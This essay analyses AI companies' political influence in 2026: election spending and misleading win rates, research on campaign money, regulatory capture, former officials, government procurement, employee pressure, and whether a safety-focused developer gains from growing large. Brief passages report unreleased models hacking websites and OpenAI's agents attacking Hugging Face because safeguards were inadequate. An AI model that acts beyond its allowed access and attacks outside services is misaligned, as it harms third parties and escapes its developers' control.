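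The populist groups' record has the same weakness. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 wins involved only ten candidates. A Democratic wave could explain the defeats of the nine Republicans among them, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

AI may still have changed some votes. In an exit poll reported in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but even more cited the cost of living, corruption and the Iran war. Many of those who cited AI would presumably have voted the same way anyway.

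### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, a rate of about 92%. White divided the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake won 74 out of 74 where its candidate was the favourite, and 10 out of 18 where the race was competitive. (These add up to 84 out of 92, so the two counts differ slightly.)

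A network's overall win rate is an average of its results in the two kinds of race:

overall win rate = (share of safe races × win rate there) + (share of competitive races × win rate there).

With White's figures, the overall win rate is (80% × 100%) + (20% × 56%), or about 91%. Fairshake could have raised it to 96% without persuading any more voters by adding another 108 races that its candidates were certain to win, each of which could cost very little. The result is much worse when measured by money instead of races, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

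A win rate in competitive races is more useful, but it does not measure influence either. Fairshake's candidates won 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%. If they would have won only six without the money, it gained four seats. If they would have won 10 anyway, it made no difference to the total, and if they would have won 12, it lost two seats.

Losses, like Fairshake's 74 safe wins, do not prove whether election spending worked. Gage reports that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered. If each of its candidates had a 50% chance of winning, all three would still lose one time in eight, and all three were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party.

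### What campaign spending usually achieves

Political scientists have long tried to separate the effect of money from the strength of the candidates who attract it. In 1978 Gary Jacobson found that challengers for Congress did better when they spent more, but incumbents seemed to gain little from their own spending. One explanation is that voters already know the incumbent. But strong challengers also raise more money, which makes their spending look more effective than it is.

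Steven Levitt tried to remove this problem in 1994 by studying elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Each candidate's appeal stayed roughly the same, so comparing the contests gave a better estimate of the effect of spending. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a House candidate less than a third of a percentage point. By that estimate, the $590,000 that American Mission spent on Aaron Flint, a Republican who lost in Montana, would have gained him less than one point. Levitt studied spending by candidates, and a super PAC usually pays more for the same television time, so the effect may have been even smaller.

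Experiments have found that persuasion depends heavily on the type of election. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on advertising and contact with voters. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choices was zero in general elections, where most voters follow their party. The experiments did find effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. In 2022, however, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising also moved votes in general elections. The effect was larger in contests for Congress and state offices than for president, because voters know less about congressional and state candidates.

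In 2006, a candidate for governor of Texas let researchers choose at random where his early television advertisements ran. Support rose sharply where they aired, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Money spent months before a vote may therefore achieve little unless the spending continues.

These findings support the AI networks' decision to spend most of their money on primaries. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about five times what Leading the Future spent on the general election. But their spending mostly cancelled out in the Bores race, and results elsewhere were poor. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Cryptocurrency groups spent at least $12.8 million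 of that, so AI groups' losses were smaller than the total suggests.

Kalla and Broockman also noted that general-election campaigns can persuade voters when a candidate has taken an unusually unpopular position. This helps the opponents of AI companies more than the companies, because a group that tells voters a senator supports unpopular data centres may win some of them over. The industry has no equally popular message about itself, and Leading the Future could not make up for this by having more money.

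### Fear, loyalty and backlash

A network can influence Congress without changing any election result. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill.

The threat of spending can also influence far more legislators than the spending itself could. The $20 million that Leading the Future has left would pay for only two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. If 50 legislators were thinking of sponsoring strict AI bills, at most two would face such a campaign, but none would know in advance who would be targeted. All 50 would therefore have some reason to be careful until the network had spent the money.

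The threat works only if politicians believe the money can hurt them. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. In 2026 cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of the groups' power in Congress came from fear, and that legislators now have far less to fear. Bores's narrow loss probably weakened the AI networks' threat in the same way. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won.

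Donations to candidates in safe seats, who don't need the money to win the general election, may also earn their loyalty. By Rouhandeh's count, Ritchie Torres, a congressman from a safely Democratic district in New York, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that favour AI. However, he already leaned towards the industry on Newsweek's scale of legislators' AI positions. Networks mostly support people who agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation caused it.

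The populist group Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", so that candidates refuse it or lose votes by accepting it. If it succeeds, a developer's wealth will become a liability in elections, and the richest companies and owners will have the most to lose by spending openly. They could respond by spending less, or by giving more through non-profits that do not name their donors.

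The networks say that one election is too short a test. Leading the Future called its work a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said after the election that his side had shown its might, although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future has the stronger case for a long timescale, because it can build relationships with safe incumbents over many years. But the industry side spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, $18.5 million against $11 million by Rouhandeh's count, so many of the relationships it paid for are with politicians who will be in the minority when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

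## Influence through expertise, dependence and staff, and the costs of being visible

Election spending did little for AI companies in 2026, and lobbying reports cover only part of their dealings with governments. Companies also explain the technology to officials, propose ideas that laws are based on, hire former officials, pay for research and sell services that governments come to depend on. A small developer can do several of these things if it has a leading model or a good reputation. Being large and well known also hurts a company politically, since it attracts investigations, lawsuits and public hostility. Researchers can constrain companies too, because some campaign against their own employers' policies.

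Critics often describe industry influence as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest, so evidence that a company has influence is not enough to establish capture.

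### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most in AI.

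| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence academics who in turn influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
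| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

These numbers measure which channels the experts worried about, not how well each channel works. Some are also out of date. Only four experts called donations and gifts important, but the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future began.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They would also have had trouble agreeing on what counted as capture, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but every other goal came up in fewer than half of the interviews.

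Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from an experts' collection of stories about capture and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles.

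Two people read each article. Before discussing their choices, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes hyping technology and complaining about unfair rules, which companies can do without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their work is more useful as a list of things to look for.

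### Technical knowledge and the agenda

Officials need developers' help because developers know the most about their own models. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies prefer to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more of them. Companies can also withhold information. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

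Influence through expertise depends mainly on having a leading model. A company with ten times the revenue but a weaker model has less to tell officials about what the most capable systems can do. A large developer can more easily spare staff to answer officials' questions, but a small one can usually do so too.

Governments could reduce their dependence by hiring experts, but high private pay makes this difficult. A policy brief by von Knebel for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, discusses several alternatives, each with problems. For example, a company can lend staff to a regulator, but they may expect to return to the company. Some of Wei's interviewees described companies paying for technical posts inside government. The former staffer said offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. This could be because of industry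 influence, or because experts spot rules that would not work.

Agenda-setting depends more on reputation. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would adopt as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic was a small company then, but other leading developers published similar policies, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish theirs. Some of Wei's interviewees worried that such policies would set the agenda for regulation. That would be capture if lawmakers would otherwise have written better rules, but Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

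Companies can also influence what counts as enough evidence for governments to regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting it, because developers hold much of the evidence and don't have to share it. The paper compares some calls for more research to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation.

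One of their targets is a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The ties do not make the article's argument wrong, but a legislator would have wanted to know about them. Only one of the five worked for a very large company, Meta, and the others had co-founded smaller ones. Funding research on a large scale requires wealth, but many academics have ties to small companies that regulation could also affect.

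### Who gives regulators evidence

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. Anyone can comment, so companies might use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials with information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies.

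They began with 13,698 comments and removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which mostly came from individuals. This left 2,664. They then used an AI model to find every source cited in each comment. In a set of comments that people had labelled by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

At equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation.

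| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university's would cite between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Some companies may leave legal arguments to their associations, in which case the companies' own comments would make their overall effort look weaker than it is.

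Commenters of all kinds cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these citations. Ten were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by giving them more information than anyone else.

However, citations are an imperfect measure of useful evidence. A regulator may learn more from a developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests without citing anything than from a university that cites 20 papers the regulator has already read. The study also puts all businesses in one group, so it cannot compare large developers with small ones, or developers with companies that only use AI.

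The study also does not measure whether the comments changed anything, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they referred to a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to make the rule easier to defend in court.

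### Former officials

A former official knows how a government makes decisions and whom to call. Two of Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined Mistral and lobbied to exempt it from parts of the EU AI Act. Mistral's small size evidently did not prevent this. A start-up needs only enough money or shares to attract one well-connected person, and its shares may be worth more to that person than a large company's salary.

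Another interviewee mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The former aide may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the largest technology companies and OpenAI's main investor, so it might have received two places anyway.

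Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry in the 100 news articles they studied, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the officials still owned part of a company while in office. News articles mostly report famous cases, so these figures do not show how common such moves are.

Large companies may have more of an advantage before officials leave government. An official who hopes for a job in industry has a reason to stay on good terms with likely employers, and a company that hires 50 policy staff a year is a more likely employer than one that hires two. This advantage depends on how many policy staff a company hires, so a fast-growing developer could have it too. Some interviewees expected more officials to move to industry once governments enforced AI laws, because companies would pay well for people who had written those laws.

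### Governments as customers

A company can also gain influence by selling a government something the government would struggle to replace. Suppose an agency would have to spend $50 million on retraining staff and rewriting software to change suppliers. Its current supplier can then offer terms up to $50 million worse than a rival's before the agency would save money by leaving. This power mostly disappears if the agency already uses two suppliers and can easily shift work between them.

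Very large companies have an advantage here because governments already use their office software and cloud computing, and adding AI to an existing contract is easier than finding a new supplier. A small developer can also become hard to replace if its model is much better than the alternatives, but that advantage lasts only as long as its technical lead.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a customer's dependence can give a company little protection. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on how the military used its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. This label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The Pentagon was evidently willing to bear the cost of replacing Anthropic's models.

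Courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon was entitled to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products did not meaningfully threaten national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision in a separate case, finding "ample support" for the label, though one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump.

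By then Anthropic was one of the world's most valuable private companies, with a leading model and experienced lobbyists, but it still did not have enough influence to keep the Pentagon as a customer on its own terms. A smaller developer might have given in sooner because it needed the money, so Anthropic's wealth may have helped it refuse.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt small ones?

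Some critics argue that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens their rivals more. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes this as "raising their rivals' costs". It borrows the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noted that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers, who wanted the legal shops closed. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers.

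Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. If the law drives out small rivals with combined annual sales of $100 million, and the large developer wins all their customers at a 20% profit margin, it gains $20 million a year. After paying for compliance, it is $10 million a year better off, so it has good reason to support the law.

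In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly against writing new laws for new technologies, because a few companies care a great deal about the details while most voters hardly notice them, which gives the companies the most influence over the wording. Dickinson prefers to rely on existing laws about fraud, negligence and contracts. But existing laws can also favour large companies, which can afford longer lawsuits. Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

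Exempting small developers reduces a large developer's incentive to support such a law. If the law in the example applied only above $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's main duties do, the small rivals would survive, and the large developer would pay $10 million without gaining from their exit. But a developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 1.7% of it to comply, 17 times the share that the developer with $10 billion pays, so large developers could still gain at the expense of medium-sized ones.

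*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. It adds that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, might capture an AI regulator instead and use it to protect their jobs from AI, which would hurt developers of every size.

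Most of Wei's interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers had no reason to seek protection because they had not yet succeeded commercially. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is no longer true. Another thought regulation could hardly keep out competitors when a training run costs billions of dollars. This is still a good argument at the frontier, where spending $10 million on compliance would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. It is weaker for start-ups that build cheaper models, because the same expense would be a larger share of their costs.

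A narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. The former congressional staffer told Wei that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up and it doesn't. This could explain some of the support for SB 53 among developers with published safety policies. But a small developer that already followed the same practices would benefit too, so the advantage comes from complying early, not from size.

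### Investigations and public hostility

Size has the most direct effect on antitrust investigations, since antitrust law mainly concerns companies with a lot of market power. A small developer could not face a monopolisation case, however good its model was. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law, was investigating whether Microsoft had illegally monopolised parts of the business computing market with its cloud software and AI products. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that at least half a dozen competitors had received demands for information.

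Small developers can still be drawn into regulatory inquiries through their partners. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller than the other three companies but had accepted billions of dollars from them.

Other investigations have less to do with size. On 14 October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, including cases in which unreleased models had hacked websites. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing and privacy policies. Curi also reported that the FTC planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News'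 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Alphabet and Meta did not appear in these reports, though both have far more revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the wider investigation did include METR, a much smaller independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC therefore seems to have chosen its targets for their role in frontier AI safety rather than their size.

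The burden of an investigation depends on the organisation's size. If answering the FTC cost $10 million, Anthropic could pay with about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the same bill could use up a small non-profit's whole annual budget. An investigation could therefore put an independent safety group out of business.

OpenAI has had the most trouble with American states. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states for information about its advertising and how it keeps people using its products. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) called this the broadest investigation state governments had ever launched against an AI company. On the day of the FTC subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

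California brought its own suit on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was foreseeable because safeguards were inadequate. The cases about ChatGPT depend partly on how many people use it, since a product with more users can harm more people. The California case depends on what OpenAI's models could do and how the company controlled them, so a much smaller developer with equally capable agents could have faced a similar suit.

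Public hostility makes officials less willing to help a company, even one with good lobbyists. It tends to fall on well-known companies, which are not always the largest. OpenAI is much smaller than Alphabet, but ChatGPT is a household name. One company's conduct can also affect its competitors. In October Trump's new AI task force accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and announced that every developer would have to report and fix incidents immediately. Smaller developers that had no part in the dispute had to follow the same order.

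### Researchers with a political voice

Researchers who are hard to replace can influence a developer's politics by threatening to leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how some of them used this power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to donate another $25 million to a political group that researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. It recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI.

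More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". At Anthropic, researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly criticised Anthropic's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

The employees may be taking too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology, and executives were also responding to public anger and recent safety incidents. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to accept some regulation even if its staff had said nothing. The cancelled donation is better evidence of employees' influence, though the poor reputation of AI money in politics also gave OpenAI good reason to cancel it.

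Employees' influence over a company can weaken its influence in Washington, because a lobbyist has less to offer if staff may reverse the company's position a month later. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies opposed some proposals and later supported them. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called it an incredible partner.

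It is uncertain whether employees lose this leverage as a developer grows. A developer has a financial reason to give in if

n × q × L > C

where n is the number of researchers who object, q is the chance that each will leave if ignored, L is the loss from each departure after the company has found the best available replacement, and C is the cost of giving in. If 20 researchers object, each has a 10% chance of leaving and each departure would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $100 million. The company should then give up a $25 million donation to satisfy them, but not a contract that would earn it $500 million.

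Growth affects L in two opposite ways. Tripling the computing budget makes each researcher's ideas worth more, so the expected loss could rise to $300 million. But a larger company also has more people who can take over a researcher's work. If these replacements could do 90% as well, the expected loss would fall to $30 million. A few people with rare knowledge could therefore keep their leverage in a very large company, while most of their colleagues lost it. Growth can also raise C, because larger companies tend to compete for larger contracts.

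Petitions probably lose force more predictably as a company grows. A thousand signatures would be 19% of Anthropic's staff but only 0.5% of Alphabet's. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three outspoken employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the firings may have had nothing to do with politics, but they could still make other employees more careful.

Google's history fits the idea that employees' leverage shrinks as a company grows. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. By 2026 Alphabet had more than twice as many employees, and Google signed the Pentagon agreement over which Alex Turner resigned. But by then several rivals also wanted military contracts, and Washington had become much more hostile to companies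 that refused them, so Google might have signed even if it had not grown.

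## Whether a safety-focused developer gains from being large

As a developer grows, its employees may lose influence over it, but it may gain influence over governments and rivals. Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore want the most careful developer to become large. People often call this the "seat at the table" argument and mostly apply it to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in part because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough.

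### The argument for growth

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and only a developer with a lot of money and computing power can build them.
2. Such a developer attracts strong researchers, who then do more safety work than they would have done elsewhere.
3. Officials take a major company more seriously than a small one, an academic or a campaigner.
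4. Rivals copy safety practices once a successful company has shown that they are affordable.

If all this is true, and the developer stays more careful than its competitors, its growth reduces the risk from AI.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a safety group would want to build frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need full access to a model to study its inner workings or retrain it, which they do not get by paying to use another company's model. Outsiders can now do some of this work on models that developers publish in full, but not on a company's unreleased models.

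Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, that commercial success gives the company more impact on policy and industry norms. They call Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

Whether AI is "coming regardless" matters a great deal, because a company that makes it arrive sooner may do more harm than its caution prevents. Anthropic's founders are not neutral judges of this, since they helped start the race they later described as inevitable. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more computing power, and led the training of GPT-3.

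### Whether officials listen because of size

Anthropic seems to have had access to officials long before it was large. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder who was recruiting him in late 2022 or early 2023 that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, spoke with him regularly and trusted him. Vendrov decided then to join. He was writing from memory, and the co-founder had an obvious reason to impress him, but if the claim was true, Anthropic's technical knowledge and contacts were enough to gain this access while it was still small.

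People with no company behind them can also get a hearing. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong post, describes outreach that, without an existing political network, persuaded 33% of those approached to take extinction risks from AI seriously. This is weak evidence of influence over policy, because agreeing that a risk is serious is much easier than voting for a costly law. The experts whose advice shaped California's SB 53 are a better example, since the final law resembled their recommendations.

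Anthropic's size has not made officials agree with it, as its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department showed. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warned investors in its prospectus that its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. A small non-profit with the same opinions would probably have had less access, but it would have had no government contracts to lose.

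Unlike academics and non-profits, a developer can cite its own accounts as evidence when it tells a legislator that a safety rule is affordable. A developer of any size can do this, but a legislator may doubt that the whole industry can afford the rule if the only company following it has few customers.

### Whether the researchers would have worked on safety anyway

Many of Anthropic's safety researchers would probably have done similar work elsewhere. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. An informal estimate that more than half of the effective altruist movement's safety talent works at Anthropic is therefore evidence of how concentrated that talent has become, but little evidence of how many people the company added to the field.

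The benefit of hiring safety researchers also depends on how much more productive they become and how much of their work is shared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic hires 100 safety researchers, 80 of whom would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere. If its models and computing power make each of them 50% more productive, they do as much as 150 researchers outside, for a gain of 70. But if Anthropic keeps so much of their work secret that the world gets only half the benefit, they do only as much good as 75 outside researchers, five fewer than the 80 who would have done safety work anyway.

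Joe Carlsmith's career illustrates both effects. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at a large charitable funder, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He would very likely have continued to work on AI risk if Anthropic had not hired him. But he went there to help design Claude's character, and then wrote significant parts of the constitution used in its training. Only a developer could have offered him that job, and the work matters more if many people use the model.

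A reputation for safety can also attract people who make models more capable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed in its mission. He first worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. If idealistic engineers like him would not have worked for another AI company, Anthropic's reputation has sped up AI development as well as safety research.

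### Why rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy

The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals is that they introduced policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted such frameworks.

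Anthropic was still small when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, so its size cannot explain why much bigger companies later published similar policies. It credited ARC Evals, a small non-profit now called METR, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Governments also pushed companies in the same direction. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and some of them might never have done so just to keep up with Anthropic.

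Companies also copied the parts that burdened them least. A framework that a company writes, interprets and can revise itself does not have to slow it down. Anthropic says some companies have also adopted filters like its own for blocking dangerous questions about biological weapons. This is more impressive, because such filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions. But the agreement about risks that Anthropic hoped for mostly did not follow. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, so it had a weak case for asking others to act.

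If growth makes rivals more likely to follow Anthropic when it strengthens its safety commitments, it also makes them more likely to follow when it weakens them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and version 3.0 dropped this in February 2026. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more hostile response, asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

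### Whether growth changes the developer's aims

Zarkesh thinks the belief that Anthropic is safer than its competitors has made the company less cautious. He argues that if the world is better off with Anthropic ahead, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can seem altruistic. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally thought it desirable to push the frontier forward. Anthropic supported the early part of this account in a 2023 statement, which said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it.

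Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause is close to the reasoning that Zarkesh criticises. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This problem is real, as Williams and Freund accept, but it also means that growth had not given Anthropic the freedom to stop on its own. Under the new policy, it will adopt some stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A large company does not necessarily have such a lead, and one with equally capable competitors would have no more room to slow down than a small company.

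Defenders reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised regular public reports on the risks from its models. However, Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress, and a report that admits an unacceptable risk would alarm the public less than a pause would.

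The stock market listing adds a financial reason to keep going. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million for everyone else if the total includes the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each. Delaying a model could cost them a lot of money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors, but the co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release.

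On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic is less willing to make such sacrifices, since the document treats a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. The two positions are compatible only as long as Anthropic becomes confident in each model before its rivals get too far ahead. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use is the best evidence for Amodei's claim, because a large company lost an important customer over it. But Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business without falling behind in research.

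### More competition

A safety-focused company that reaches the frontier gives every other developer one more rival to beat. Anthropic recognised this danger in 2023, writing that it had to avoid accelerating dangerous technology without being so cautious that safety researchers were left with outdated models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in 2026 is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. On the day the company went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to improve AI.

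The April Fools' post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* makes fun of how such researchers keep leaving AI laboratories to found safer ones, and urges those at Anthropic to do the same. The serious objection behind the joke is that each group that leaves to build AI more carefully adds another competitor.

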